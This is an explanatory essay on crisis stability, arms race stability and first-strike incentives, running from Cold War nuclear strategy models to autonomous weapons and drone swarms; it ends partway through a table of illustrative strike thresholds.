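# Crisis stability, arms race stability and first-strike incentives under military autonomy

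## What do crisis stability, arms race stability and military autonomy mean?

A military balance has crisis stability when neither side would gain by attacking first in a crisis. It has arms race stability when one side's new weapons do not set off an escalating series of responses. American strategists developed both ideas during the Cold War to think about nuclear missiles. Later writers applied them to tanks and aircraft, and more recently to military autonomy. Military autonomy means giving software tasks that soldiers used to do, sometimes including choosing what to attack.

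The two ideas often appear together under the name "strategic stability". Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in nuclear arms talks with Russia, counted three broad uses of the term (cited in Carnegie Endowment, 2013). The narrowest combines both ideas, meaning that there is no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, SIPRI, 2025) uses the term only for the lack of incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Writers who seem to disagree about strategic stability are therefore sometimes just defining it differently.

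### The two definitions

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) defines crisis stability as the degree to which the characteristics of nuclear forces might, in a crisis, "reduce incentives to initiate the use of nuclear weapons". Many later authors borrow this wording. The agency advised the US Congress on technical questions, and its report examined the Reagan administration's plans for defences against Soviet missiles.

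The definition assumes a leader who weighs the risk of striking first against the risk of waiting and being struck. The temptation to strike grows as the hope of avoiding war shrinks, and as the gap widens between how the country would fare going first and how it would fare going second. Formal models turn this comparison into a threshold probability. Forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate narrow the gap. The agency pointed out that this gives the leader both less to gain from striking and less reason to fear that the enemy sees something to gain. Missile submarines hidden at sea narrow the gap, while large numbers of accurate missiles able to destroy the other side's retaliatory forces widen it.

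The agency counted a weapon as destabilising if it added significant incentives to attack, particularly to attack before leaders could gather reliable information and think through their options. Much of the later argument about autonomous weapons depends on the part about time.

Crisis stability in this sense is a matter of degree, and it concerns only how weapons affect the chance that a crisis leads to war. The dispute, the leaders' characters and their military doctrines also affect that chance. Governments do not buy weapons only to maximise crisis stability. Both superpowers built missiles that could destroy the other's missiles because they also wanted to limit the damage, or even prevail, if deterrence failed.

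The agency defined arms race stability in terms of how a state's planned weapons deployments will affect the speed and extent of the arms race. A deployment is destabilising in this sense only if it starts a spiral, in which the other side responds and the first side then builds up further. The agency did not assume that every spiral is bad. A race in purely defensive systems might wind down once both sides felt protected, and a state confident of winning at a bearable cost might welcome a race. But it warned that a race could cost billions, leave both sides roughly where they began, and produce weapons that make the next crisis more dangerous.

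### How one kind of instability feeds the other

That last possibility happened with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target.

Strategists came to dislike missiles with multiple warheads because they can let whichever side shoots first win the exchange, even when both sides have equal forces. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys 50 enemy missiles and has none left, while the victim still has 50. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with the 200 warheads on 20 missiles and keep 80 missiles in reserve.

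The real numbers were less extreme but followed the same pattern. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010), the United States began deploying a three-warhead missile in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed and then overtook it. The Soviet force came to include 308 SS-18 missiles with ten warheads each. Western strategists thought these could destroy 65 to 80 percent of American silos, using two warheads per silo, and still leave more than 1,000 warheads. In 2010 the US government decided to return its silo-based missiles to one warhead each, saying this would reduce the incentives for either side to strike first.

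MIRVs came in large part from an arms race. Henry Kissinger, then US national security adviser, testified in 1972 that the United States had first developed them as a hedge against missile defences, in a passage that the Stimson Center reproduces. Sending more warheads could make up for those the enemy might shoot down. Arms control also encouraged MIRVs. The talks of the late 1960s aimed to limit missiles and bombers but not warheads, so each side had reason to load as many warheads as it could onto each missile.

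A weapon invented to get past missile defences later became an argument for building them. By 1985 some American strategists feared their silos might not survive an attack, and the Office of Technology Assessment described a US response that included more accurate missiles, better bombers and faster research on missile defence.

The vulnerable silos detracted from crisis stability, but they were not the only factor. The agency judged that the forces of the mid-1980s were still "fairly stabilizing" overall, since each side could inflict devastating retaliation even after a full-scale first strike.

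### From nuclear to conventional forces

The same reasoning applies to conventional weapons. An air force that can destroy its rival's aircraft on the runway has an advantage in going first, and so does an army that can overrun its neighbour before the neighbour mobilises. The stakes are lower than with nuclear weapons, because the victim of a conventional first strike may lose a battle or a province, and the attacker does not have to expect retaliation that destroys its own cities.

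The most ambitious attempt to apply the idea to conventional forces was the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which the members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990. The preamble, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), sets the aim of eliminating "the capability for launching surprise attack and for initiating large-scale offensive action". Each alliance accepted the same ceilings between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains:

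| Equipment | Ceiling for each alliance |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 |

The treaty required some ground equipment to be kept in storage; for example, no more than 16,500 of the 20,000 tanks could be with active units. Stored tanks take time to bring out, and inspectors or satellites may notice their removal. Nuclear strategists mostly wanted to protect the forces that would retaliate, whereas the treaty's negotiators set out to shrink the forces that could attack suddenly.

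By most accounts, the treaty worked for a while. In *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, Graef credits it with helping to destroy more than 70,000 pieces of equipment, although he notes that estimates start at 50,000. Russia stopped implementing the treaty in 2007 and withdrew on 7 November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended it. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)* (2025) stresses that they did not terminate it and that the parties could in principle revive it if Russia substantially changed its conduct.

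A revived treaty would almost immediately raise the question of how to count drones. The text defines a combat aircraft by its wings and weapons and doesn't mention a crew, so on a plain reading a large armed drone counts toward the limit of 6,800. But the negotiators were thinking of aircraft that an inspector could find and count on an airfield, and small drones that fit in a van are harder to find and count. Graef expects that any successor will have to cover uncrewed systems, which he lists among the technologies that have become more relevant to surprise attack.

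### First strikes, preemptive and preventive

A first strike, in the broad sense, is the attack that opens the fighting, whatever weapons it uses. Nuclear strategists often use the term more narrowly to mean a nuclear attack on the enemy's nuclear forces. Most of the first strikes that autonomous weapons might encourage would be conventional, such as drone attacks on air bases, radars or ships.

The two are not completely separate, because some equipment serves both nuclear and conventional war. Chernavskikh and Palayer give the example of American early-warning satellites, which detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. A government that lost such a satellite in a conventional war might conclude that its nuclear deterrent was the real target.

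Attacks also differ in motive. A state attacks preemptively when it thinks the enemy is about to attack, and preventively when it expects the balance of power to shift against it, whether or not the enemy is planning anything now. The usual example of preemption is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, though historians still argue about whether Egypt would have attacked. Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor was preventive, because no Iraqi attack was imminent and Israel feared what Iraq might be able to do years later.

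Crisis stability is mainly about preemption, which is striking first out of fear that the other side is about to attack. Faster weapons or more vulnerable forces can strengthen the motive to preempt. The motive for prevention depends on longer-term forecasts, so a state may feel it even when there is no crisis if a rival's research is going well.

### Degrees of autonomy

A drone, or uncrewed system, is any vehicle with nobody aboard. Many drones are under close human control, so "drone" is not a synonym for "autonomous weapon". For example, a crew on the ground flies the American Reaper through a satellite link, watches its video and decides when to fire. If the link fails, the aircraft can keep flying, but nobody can order a strike.

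Automatic defences are much older than the current debate. US warships carry Phalanx, a radar-directed gun. Once the crew has switched it to automatic mode, it can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself, because a sailor would often be too slow. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, distinguish such systems from autonomous weapons because they are fixed to the ground, a ship or a trailer, shoot at objects and not at people, and repeat a pre-programmed action within tight limits.

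An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition is close to the one the US Defense Department adopted in 2012. The Israeli-made Harpy fits it. Harpy circles over an area, searches for enemy radar signals and dives on a radar that matches its stored list, without an operator approving the particular target. Read literally, the definition also covers Phalanx. Altmann and Sauer had in mind a more demanding standard, a machine that operates for long periods in open and changing surroundings and attacks many kinds of target, including people. They could therefore write in 2017 that autonomous weapons were "not yet operational", although Harpy had been in service for years.

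Some drones used in the war in Ukraine fall between these categories. Both sides use attack drones that software steers over the last stretch to a target the operator has picked, so jamming the radio link no longer saves the target. The operator cannot call off the attack during that stretch. Making a weapon more autonomous may take only new software. In 2017, Altmann and Sauer already thought it feasible to convert a remotely controlled drone to fire when an algorithm recognised a simple pattern.

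A swarm is a group of uncrewed systems that coordinate with one another instead of each following a separate operator. The best-known early demonstration came in October 2016, when the US Defense Department flew 103 small Perdix drones that adjusted their formation and made decisions collectively. Ukrainian units have used software from the company Swarmer in combat. After a human approves the target, the software lets a small group of drones determine which one strikes and when. A swarm therefore need not be an autonomous weapon in the full sense, and an autonomous weapon such as the Harpy can operate alone.

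AI that supports decisions does not fire weapons itself. The US military's Maven Smart System, a version of which NATO bought in 2025, combines satellite images, drone video and other data, marks possible targets and helps staff match them to available weapons. It would influence a crisis through the people who read its output. Chernavskikh and Palayer worry that recommendations nobody can inspect may bias a commander towards acting, which is a different danger from a machine that acts by itself.

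### Three answers

The debate over how automation affects stability predates modern AI. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment considered space-based missile defences that would have to respond automatically. It noted that a malfunction might start a fatal chain of action and reaction between the two sides' forces. It also noted an argument that automation could be stabilising, because planners would have to decide calmly and in advance how to respond. The literature is now divided between three main views.

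The first view is that autonomy destabilises. Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to spread easily, start an arms race and make escalation in a crisis more likely. James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear strategy, likewise emphasises that AI can speed up war and cut the time for decisions.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that states have less reason to automate in dangerous ways when they are confident in their second-strike forces, those able to survive a first strike and retaliate. He also argues that the risk changes over time as users trust a new technology too much or too little.

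Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, doubt that technology often decides whether wars start. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, they describe how AI could lead to war, for example by shifting the balance of power, but judge that it probably will not.

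## When is it better to strike than to wait?

A government that fears an attack has two bad options. It can strike first and start a war that might otherwise never have happened, or it can wait and lose little if the enemy was bluffing but a great deal if it wasn't.

### The strike threshold

Four quantities are enough to describe the choice. Let *a* be the loss from a war that the government starts and *b* the loss from a war that the enemy starts. Let *w* be the expected loss from waiting if no attack comes now, perhaps because the government will have to give way in the dispute or fight later, on worse terms. Let *p* be the government's estimate of the chance that the enemy will attack if the government waits.

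Striking costs *a*. Waiting costs *b* if the attack comes and *w* if it doesn't. Striking therefore looks better when

*a* < *pb* + (1 − *p*)*w*

which, as long as *b* is larger than *w*, is the same as

*p* > (*a* − *w*) / (*b* − *w*)

The fraction on the right is the strike threshold, the believed probability of attack above which striking first looks better than waiting. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist, worked out the same threshold in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), using gains instead of losses, and called it the "critical risk".

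The numbers below are illustrative. Only their proportions matter, since doubling every cost leaves the threshold where it was.

| Case | *a* | *b* | *w* | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 100 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Forces survive a first blow better | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Baseline, but waiting has a cost of its own | 40 | 100 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Baseline, but waiting costs more than attacking | 40 | 100 | 50 | Below zero |

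In the baseline case, the government does better to strike once it thinks an attack is more than 40 percent likely. If it hides or hardens its forces so that it would lose 60 instead of 100 in a war the enemy starts, the threshold rises to 67 percent. If that loss (*b*) fell to the loss in a war the government starts (*a*), the threshold would be 100 percent, and fear of attack alone would never be a reason to strike.

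The cost of waiting lowers the threshold. In the baseline case, a waiting cost of only 10 brings it down to 33 percent. Once *w* is larger than *a*, the government does better to attack even if it is certain that the enemy has no plans to. This is a preventive attack. Temporary leads sometimes tempt states into such attacks, and they enter the rule through *w*. Leaders can feel both pressures at once, and a government that expects its position to get worse will strike at a lower perceived risk of enemy attack than one that loses less by waiting.

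The calculation must be done for both sides, because a new weapon usually changes it for both. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to base American medium-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. Its supporters argued that the missiles would increase the punishment for a Soviet attack. Ellsberg replied that a well-planned Soviet attack would destroy most of them on the ground, so they would add little punishment and would do a lot of damage only if the United States fired them first. They would therefore lower *a* for the Americans and raise *b* for the Soviets, which would lower both thresholds. The Soviets might also conclude that an American attack had become more likely, which would raise their *p*.

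### When fear feeds fear

The chance *p* that the enemy will attack depends partly on what the enemy fears. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or may think the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Even if neither is tempted enough to shoot at first, these suspicions might increase the temptation until one of them does.

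Schelling wanted to know whether this could happen to people who reason correctly. He first assigned each layer of suspicion its own probability and combined them, but abandoned this approach because each probability was a separate guess, unconnected to the others. He then built a game in which each player has a fixed chance of attacking when he shouldn't, because he is irrational, makes a mistake or secretly prefers war. Both players know both chances. Peace is worth 1 to each player, more than the 0.5 he gets from a successful surprise attack. A simultaneous attack is worth 0, and being the victim of a surprise attack is worth −0.5.

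If each player has a 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally, both still do better by waiting. Each knows this is also true of the other, so neither has further reason to worry. If the chance is 80 percent, both attack at once. The switch happens abruptly at 50 percent. Even if only one player's chance is above that threshold, both attack, because the other attacks in self-defence and the first, expecting this, attacks too.

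So the layers of suspicion add no risk in this version of the game. If the underlying risk is not already high enough to justify an attack, calm players do not raise it. This is the same test as the strike threshold. In a footnote, Schelling compared the loss from attacking by mistake (*a* − *w* in the notation above) with the loss from failing to attack by mistake (*b* − *a*). The result is reassuring, but it depends heavily on both players knowing the underlying risks and knowing that the other knows them, which is usually not true of governments in a crisis.

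In the game, a player can also be better off without the ability to achieve surprise. Suppose the enemy has a 60 percent chance of attacking irrationally. A player who can achieve surprise then does slightly better by attacking than by waiting. The enemy works this out and attacks as well, and both end up with nothing. If the player could not achieve surprise, attacking would no longer be worth it, the enemy would know that, and both would hold back. Schelling compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one of them can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

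Fear does compound if people act out of fear. If a householder facing a burglar becomes more likely to shoot as he gets more frightened, and the burglar can see this, each one's fright adds to the other's. Schelling thought that a group could behave the same way without anyone panicking. If the members of a cabinet have different thresholds for attacking, a growing danger persuades more of them to attack, and a vote for war becomes steadily more likely.

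Unreliable warning has a similar effect, even on a single rational leader. A radar crew can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. With the same equipment, the crew can make one mistake rarer only by making the other more common. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly tell its crews to act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to "retaliate" against an attack that never happened. The enemy is then in greater danger and has good reason to act on weaker evidence too.

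As an invented example, suppose that each side has a 5 percent chance of attacking in error even when it feels safe, plus half the chance it sees of the other side attacking. The two chances settle at 10 percent each. If each side adds nine-tenths instead of half, they settle at 50 percent each. That is above the baseline threshold of 40 percent, so a deliberate attack also makes sense.

Both sides would be safer if both made their warning systems less sensitive. In Schelling's model, two sides that are equally likely to attack on purpose, and must have identical systems, would even prefer to have no warning systems at all. But such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Inspectors can count radars but cannot see how long a commander will wait to be sure that an attack is real, and a state might learn that the other had broken the agreement only when the war began. Schelling thought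 it might be more practical for the richer side to pay for improvements to its enemy's warning system.

*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models two states bargaining under the threat of war. Each side's aggression encourages the other's when conflict would do little damage and the advantage of moving first is large. Otherwise, aggression by one side makes the other more cautious.

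### RAND's index of first-strike stability

Schelling and Ellsberg left the costs as variables, but in the 1980s researchers at RAND tried to estimate them for the actual American and Soviet nuclear forces. The work began with *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), and Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, explained it in a memoir that RAND published twenty years later. Kent was unhappy with the usual way of assessing deterrence, which compared the cost of peace, which is zero, with what the Soviet Union would suffer in a war it started. He thought that in a deep crisis Soviet leaders would instead compare striking first with waiting and perhaps being struck. He took the cost of waiting to be the cost of going second multiplied by the probability of having to do so, which is the rule above with *w* set to zero.

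Kent and Thaler turned the comparison into an index in 1989. They defined a side's cost in a nuclear war as the share of its own population, industry and other valued assets that it loses, plus 0.3 times the share of the enemy's that it fails to destroy. If both sides lose 70 percent, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. The researchers worked out the damage by assuming that the attacker would go for the most rewarding targets first, starting with submarines in port, then bombers on the ground and then missiles in silos. The weapons that survived were available for retaliation. They then divided each side's cost of going first by its cost of going second, and multiplied the two ratios:

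Index = (US cost of going first / US cost of going second) × (Soviet cost of going first / Soviet cost of going second)

An index of 1 means neither side gains by striking first, while an index of 0 means at least one side could avoid all costs by doing so.

When *w* is zero, the strike threshold is *a* divided by *b*, which is the ratio Kent used. His index is therefore the product of the two sides' strike thresholds. Two sides at the baseline threshold of 0.40 would score 0.16, and two sides at 0.67 would score about 0.44.

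Multiplying the thresholds loses information. An index of 0.40 could mean that both sides have a threshold of about 0.63, or that one has a threshold of 0.40 and the other has no reason to strike. The index also leaves out how likely each side thinks an attack is. Kent accepted that it covered only the part of crisis stability that depends on the forces themselves, which he called "first-strike stability". He thought that stress, bad information and misread intentions could not be quantified, and he used the index mostly to compare one set of forces with another.

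Like the Office of Technology Assessment, Kent and colleagues judged the forces of the 1980s to be fairly stable. They warned that cutting the number of weapons would not automatically improve stability and could reduce it. For example, if a treaty halved a submarine fleet and the same proportion stayed in port, fewer submarines would be left to retaliate.

They also found that putting forces on alert made the balance more stable, although most people assume the opposite. Submarines at sea and bombers ready to take off are harder to destroy, so both sides have less reason to strike first. The index measures this effect correctly, but it can't account for how the enemy interprets the alert. An enemy that sees submarines leaving port and bombers being readied may conclude that an attack is coming. Whether an alert makes a crisis more or less stable depends on which effect is larger. Kent preferred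 forces that are survivable every day, so that nobody has to order an alert during a crisis.

The index gave clearer results for missile defence. Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that nationwide defences on either side would generally erode first-strike stability. A medium-sized defence was the worst case because it would be too weak to stop a full attack but might stop the few missiles the enemy had left after a first strike, which would give its owner a strong reason to strike first. Kent recalled showing a chart of this result to a senior official in the US missile defence programme, who said "This is where we want to be" while pointing near the chart's most unstable point.

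### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats war as a choice that one government makes alone, but governments can also negotiate. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If going first brings no advantage, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 40 from a war, so both prefer any deal that gives each more than 40. If the side that strikes first wins 55 percent of the time, each can expect 45 from attacking first, and the range of acceptable deals shrinks to between 45 and 55. At 65 percent, each can expect 55, and no deal can satisfy both. According to Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, an online guide to the theory, first-strike advantages are rarely large enough to rule out every deal. Smaller advantages still narrow the range, which can make other causes more likely to lead to war.

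States also try to raise the other side's fear on purpose. The historian Francis Gavin points out in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) that Schelling, best known for wanting stable nuclear forces, also recommended exploiting the risk of war. In a memo that President Kennedy read during the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling argued that if the United States used nuclear weapons at all, it should choose targets to send Soviet leaders a message, not for their military value. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, thought this was hopeless. He said that if each side kept answering with a few more weapons, one of them would eventually decide to take the advantages of a first strike.

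Alliances can change the answer. In the hours before Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, Israel's leaders were nearly certain that war was coming, but they decided against a preemptive air strike, largely because they feared losing American support. The rule can cover this case if *a* includes the loss of an ally, but *a* then depends on what people in Washington will think, which is much harder to estimate than the number of aircraft a raid would destroy. Reputation raises the same difficulty. During the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy objected to a surprise air strike partly because it would look like Pearl Harbor.

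A government does not know *a*, *b* or *w*, and the table shows how much this matters. If it believes that the loss from an enemy attack would be between 60 and 100, its threshold is between 0.67 and 0.40, so a 50 percent chance of attack could justify either striking or waiting.

Leaders may not calculate at all. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989) presents short stories that lead plausibly to a national leader ordering a nuclear first strike, which Davis checked against research on how people reason. Most of the paths involved desperation and fatalism. The leader becomes convinced that total war is inevitable, or that the enemy will almost certainly attack if he doesn't strike first. In the rule, this means *p* jumps to nearly 1 without much evidence. Davis also found grounds for optimism, because political leaders are seldom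 overawed by technical military calculations and place enormous value on avoiding even limited damage to their country. But he doubted that these habits would always hold up under the stress of a nuclear crisis.

### How often fear of attack has started wars

Very few wars have begun because one side feared an imminent attack, which suggests that the danger the theory describes is uncommon. The political scientist Dan Reiter looked for such wars in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995). Whether a war counts depends on the attacker's motive. According to an essay from the Carnegie Council, Reiter found three in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967.

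Even these three cases are open to argument. Gavin writes that most historians now see the First World War as the result of deliberate political choices rather than of mobilisation timetables that left leaders no choice. Egypt's intentions in 1967 are also disputed. China sent its army into Korea in 1950 as American-led forces approached the Chinese border, so it was reacting to a war already under way.

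Lindley (2006) gives a much higher figure in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*. His best estimate is that 29 percent of the 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars, or about 23, were preemptive or preventive. The two counts don't necessarily conflict, because Lindley counts both kinds of war together. Together, they suggest that states have gone to war much more often because they expected their position to worsen than because they expected an attack within days.

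Cold War strategists remembered Pearl Harbor as a bolt from the blue and built much of their thinking around the danger of another one. Gavin objects that war had looked likely for months, because the United States was demanding that Japan leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and give up its gains in China and Southeast Asia. Only the choice of target was a surprise. In the terms used here, Japan's leaders attacked because *w* had become intolerable, and a less vulnerable fleet in Hawaii would not have removed that motive. Gavin takes this as a reason to look for the causes of war in politics more than in the features of weapons.

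The Carnegie Council essay suggests that preemption is so rare because a government can seldom tell whether an enemy is preparing to attack or to defend itself, and is therefore seldom sure enough that war is coming. On this account, *p* usually stays below the threshold even in a serious crisis.

*Disrupting Deterrence*, a RAND study for the US Air Force by Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues, reaches a broadly similar conclusion about newer technology. It examined eight areas of emerging technology, including automation and uncrewed systems, and concluded that a single technology typically enables a failure of deterrence rather than being its main cause, and that a marginal improvement in capability is rarely if ever decisive. This fits the rule, because a weapon that moves the threshold from 0.40 to 0.35 matters only to a government that already thinks the chance of attack is about that high.

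But Mazarr and colleagues were more worried about combinations of technologies. An aggressor with several new technologies might believe it could paralyse a whole society for long enough to get what it wanted, which would make *a* look very small. They also judged that interactions between several forms of automation carry very significant risks, especially for stability. These are expert judgements about wars that haven't happened, so they are weaker evidence than a historical count, although a historical count contains no wars between heavily automated forces.

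Preemptive war has been rare, but it can still be worth a lot of effort to prevent. If the First World War belongs on Reiter's list, then one of only three preemptive wars was among the worst in history. Small risks also add up. If each serious crisis carried a 1 percent chance of preemptive war, the chance of at least one such war in fifty crises would be about 40 percent. Davis wrote that the chance of a nuclear first strike in any given crisis was probably already small, but that the consequences would be so great that governments should try to make the chance extremely small.

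The other reply is that preemption may have been rare because governments took the danger seriously. The superpowers spent heavily on submarines, hardened silos and bombers on alert, which raised the threshold for striking first. The Six-Day War shows what can happen without such protection. Egypt had parked its aircraft in the open, and Israel destroyed most of them on the first day. If survivable forces kept preemption rare, we can infer little from the record about a future in which important forces are easy to destroy.

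Survivable forces cannot be the whole explanation, though. *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field, 2014) describes how American advocates of preventive or preemptive nuclear war repeatedly lost the argument from the late 1940s to the Cuban missile crisis. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, thought logic required an immediate attack on the Soviet Union. In his version of the game, attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does. Schelling instead assumed that both sides prefer peace even to a successful surprise attack, so only fear could make them fight.

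Truman and Eisenhower both seriously considered striking first, but neither was prepared to approve an unprovoked surprise attack. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons for part of that time, and for several years afterwards it had few that could reach the United States. American restraint in those years is therefore hard to explain by Soviet forces that could survive a first strike. Field concludes that people are less narrowly self-interested than game theorists usually assume. A simpler possibility is that both presidents thought even a war they won would be far worse than continued peace, which in the rule means that *a* was well above *w*.

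## Do vulnerable drone swarms create pressure to use them before they are lost?

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure is the temptation to use a weapon early because the enemy may otherwise destroy it. In the strike-threshold rule, it works by raising *b*, the loss from a war that the enemy starts. Drones can be easy or very hard to destroy, depending on where their owner keeps them, so some swarms create much more of this pressure than others.

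### Two swarms in a crisis

Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe political crisis in which both sides think war could break out and have deployed swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other. An attack by one swarm would reach the other before people could receive the warning and think about it, so each side lets software decide whether its swarm evades or shoots back. A swarm that holds fire until an attack is confirmed may not survive, which is a reason to program it to shoot early.

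But the sign of attack may be false. Software might mistake sunlight glinting off metal for a rocket flame, or a faulty drone might swerve towards the other side. If one swarm fires in response, the other is then under attack and fires back, turning the crisis into a war that neither government chose. Neither side could have tested this interaction beforehand, because it would not have had the other's software.

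Part of the danger is speed, which would remain even if the swarms were hard to destroy. The pressure to use a swarm before it is lost depends on how much its loss would matter. The prospect of losing a few hundred cheap drones gives their owner little reason to start a war, unless the drones are protecting something vital or the owner has little else to fight with. Altmann and Sauer also limit their claim to cases where both rivals have such weapons.

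Losing machines may also provoke people less than losing pilots. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, imagines an autonomous American aircraft ramming a Chinese drone to protect a crewed fighter. He thinks both governments would be less likely to escalate than if a pilot had died. As evidence, he contrasts the American outcry when Iran detained ten US sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December. A government can also blame a malfunction, truthfully or not, which gives both sides a way to back down.

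Leys doesn't think this makes autonomous patrols safe. Leaders may send machines where they would not have risked pilots, so confrontations could become more common even as each one becomes less dangerous. In another of his scenarios, an American autonomous aircraft preemptively attacks a Chinese air-defence system. The clash destroys both machines and their records, each government blames the other, and war begins.

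### Reasons to plan an attack

Altmann and Sauer argue that swarms would also encourage planned attacks, for three reasons. Sending machines keeps soldiers out of danger, which lowers the political risk of using force, especially in democracies. The machines can be cheap and disposable. Swarms are also hard to stop, because they can attack from many directions at once and keep going after losses. They accept that none of these factors is radically new, and that a weapon's low price does not necessarily make its owner more likely to use it, but they think the combination creates a strong incentive to attack first.

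The strike-threshold rule suggests that these three features work differently. Machines save lives and money in defence as well as in attack, so they may reduce *a*, the loss from a war the government starts, and *b* in the same proportion. If waiting brings no loss, the threshold does not change. But if waiting brings a loss of 10, halving *a* and *b* from their baseline values of 40 and 100 lowers the threshold from 0.33 to 0.25. If the loss from waiting is 25, the same halving makes attacking the better choice even when the enemy has no plans to attack. Cheaper and less bloody wars therefore mostly strengthen the motive for preventive attack.

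Swarms that are hard to stop can create a first-strike advantage, but only if the first attack destroys the forces that would have struck back. If the victim's swarm survives, its retaliation will be just as hard to stop.

### Swarms and nuclear forces

Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence*, extends the argument to nuclear-armed rivals. His main concern is that a stronger state's swarms could make a weaker state fear for its nuclear weapons and feel pressure to use those weapons before losing them. He describes four ways this could happen. Drones could search for mobile missile launchers, hunt submarines, or help other weapons find their targets and get past missile defences. They could also jam or destroy radars and air defences to clear the way for a disarming strike, a first strike meant to destroy the enemy's forces before they can be used.

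Experts disagree about whether drones could find submarines. Johnson reports that some doubt small drones' sensors could detect a deeply submerged submarine, or that their batteries would last long enough to search the open ocean. Others think drones could find submarines as they leave port or pass through narrow straits. Johnson argues that the perceived threat would be destabilising even if the swarms could not carry it out. China, for example, has relatively few missile submarines, so its commanders might worry about American underwater drones even if these were programmed to threaten only non-nuclear submarines.

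This fear would raise *b*, but it would not necessarily make a nuclear first strike attractive. A weak nuclear power that attacks a strong one can still expect devastating retaliation, so *a* is also very large. If *a* is 90 and *b* is 100, the threshold is 90 percent. The more likely danger is that the weaker state would change how it handles its nuclear weapons. Johnson mentions launching missiles on warning of an attack and giving up a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Launching on warning makes an accidental nuclear war more likely even if neither side wants to strike first.

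### Where an enemy can destroy a swarm

An enemy can attack drones in their depots, on the ships or aircraft that carry them, at their launch sites or in the air.

Carriers share a weakness with depots, which may hold hundreds of drones in one place. Small drones often need a carrier because their batteries limit their range. Altmann and Sauer cite the Perdix drones, which US fighter jets released in flight. Iran used the *Shahid Bagheri*, a container ship it had converted. US forces struck it within hours of the start of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel on 28 February 2026, according to Schuler (2026), in *CENTCOM*. A later strike set it on fire, although FlightGlobal reported that no drones appeared to be on its deck. Iran's small explosive boats proved much harder to neutralise, according to Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Iran's asymmetric survival strategy*.

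Hidden weapons become easier to see when their crews bring them out to launch. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that during the 2026 war, Israel tried to keep drones over the areas from which Iran fired its ballistic missiles, so that the drones could hit the crews before a launch. Attack drones are also vulnerable in flight, but by then their owner has already used them, so this risk gives the owner no reason to strike sooner. The exception is a swarm on patrol, which is in flight but has not yet attacked, as in Altmann and Sauer's scenario.

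Putting many drones in one place, like putting many warheads on one missile, lets an enemy destroy many weapons with only a few of its own. Suppose a state has 1,000 drones and its enemy has 20 missiles and needs two to destroy each site. If the drones are in ten depots, the enemy can destroy all of them. If there are five in each of 200 vans, it can destroy at most ten vans, carrying 50 drones, and only if it knows where to find them.

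The table uses invented numbers to show how the share of the force lost might affect the strike threshold. It sets *a* at 40 and *w*, the harm from waiting, at zero. The harm from a war that the enemy starts is also 40, plus 0.8 for every percent of the force that the first strike destroys.

| Share of the force lost in the first blow | *b* | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 120 | 0.33 |
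| 75 percent | 100 | 0.40 |
| 25 percent | 60 | 0.67 |
| 5 percent | 44 | 0.91 |

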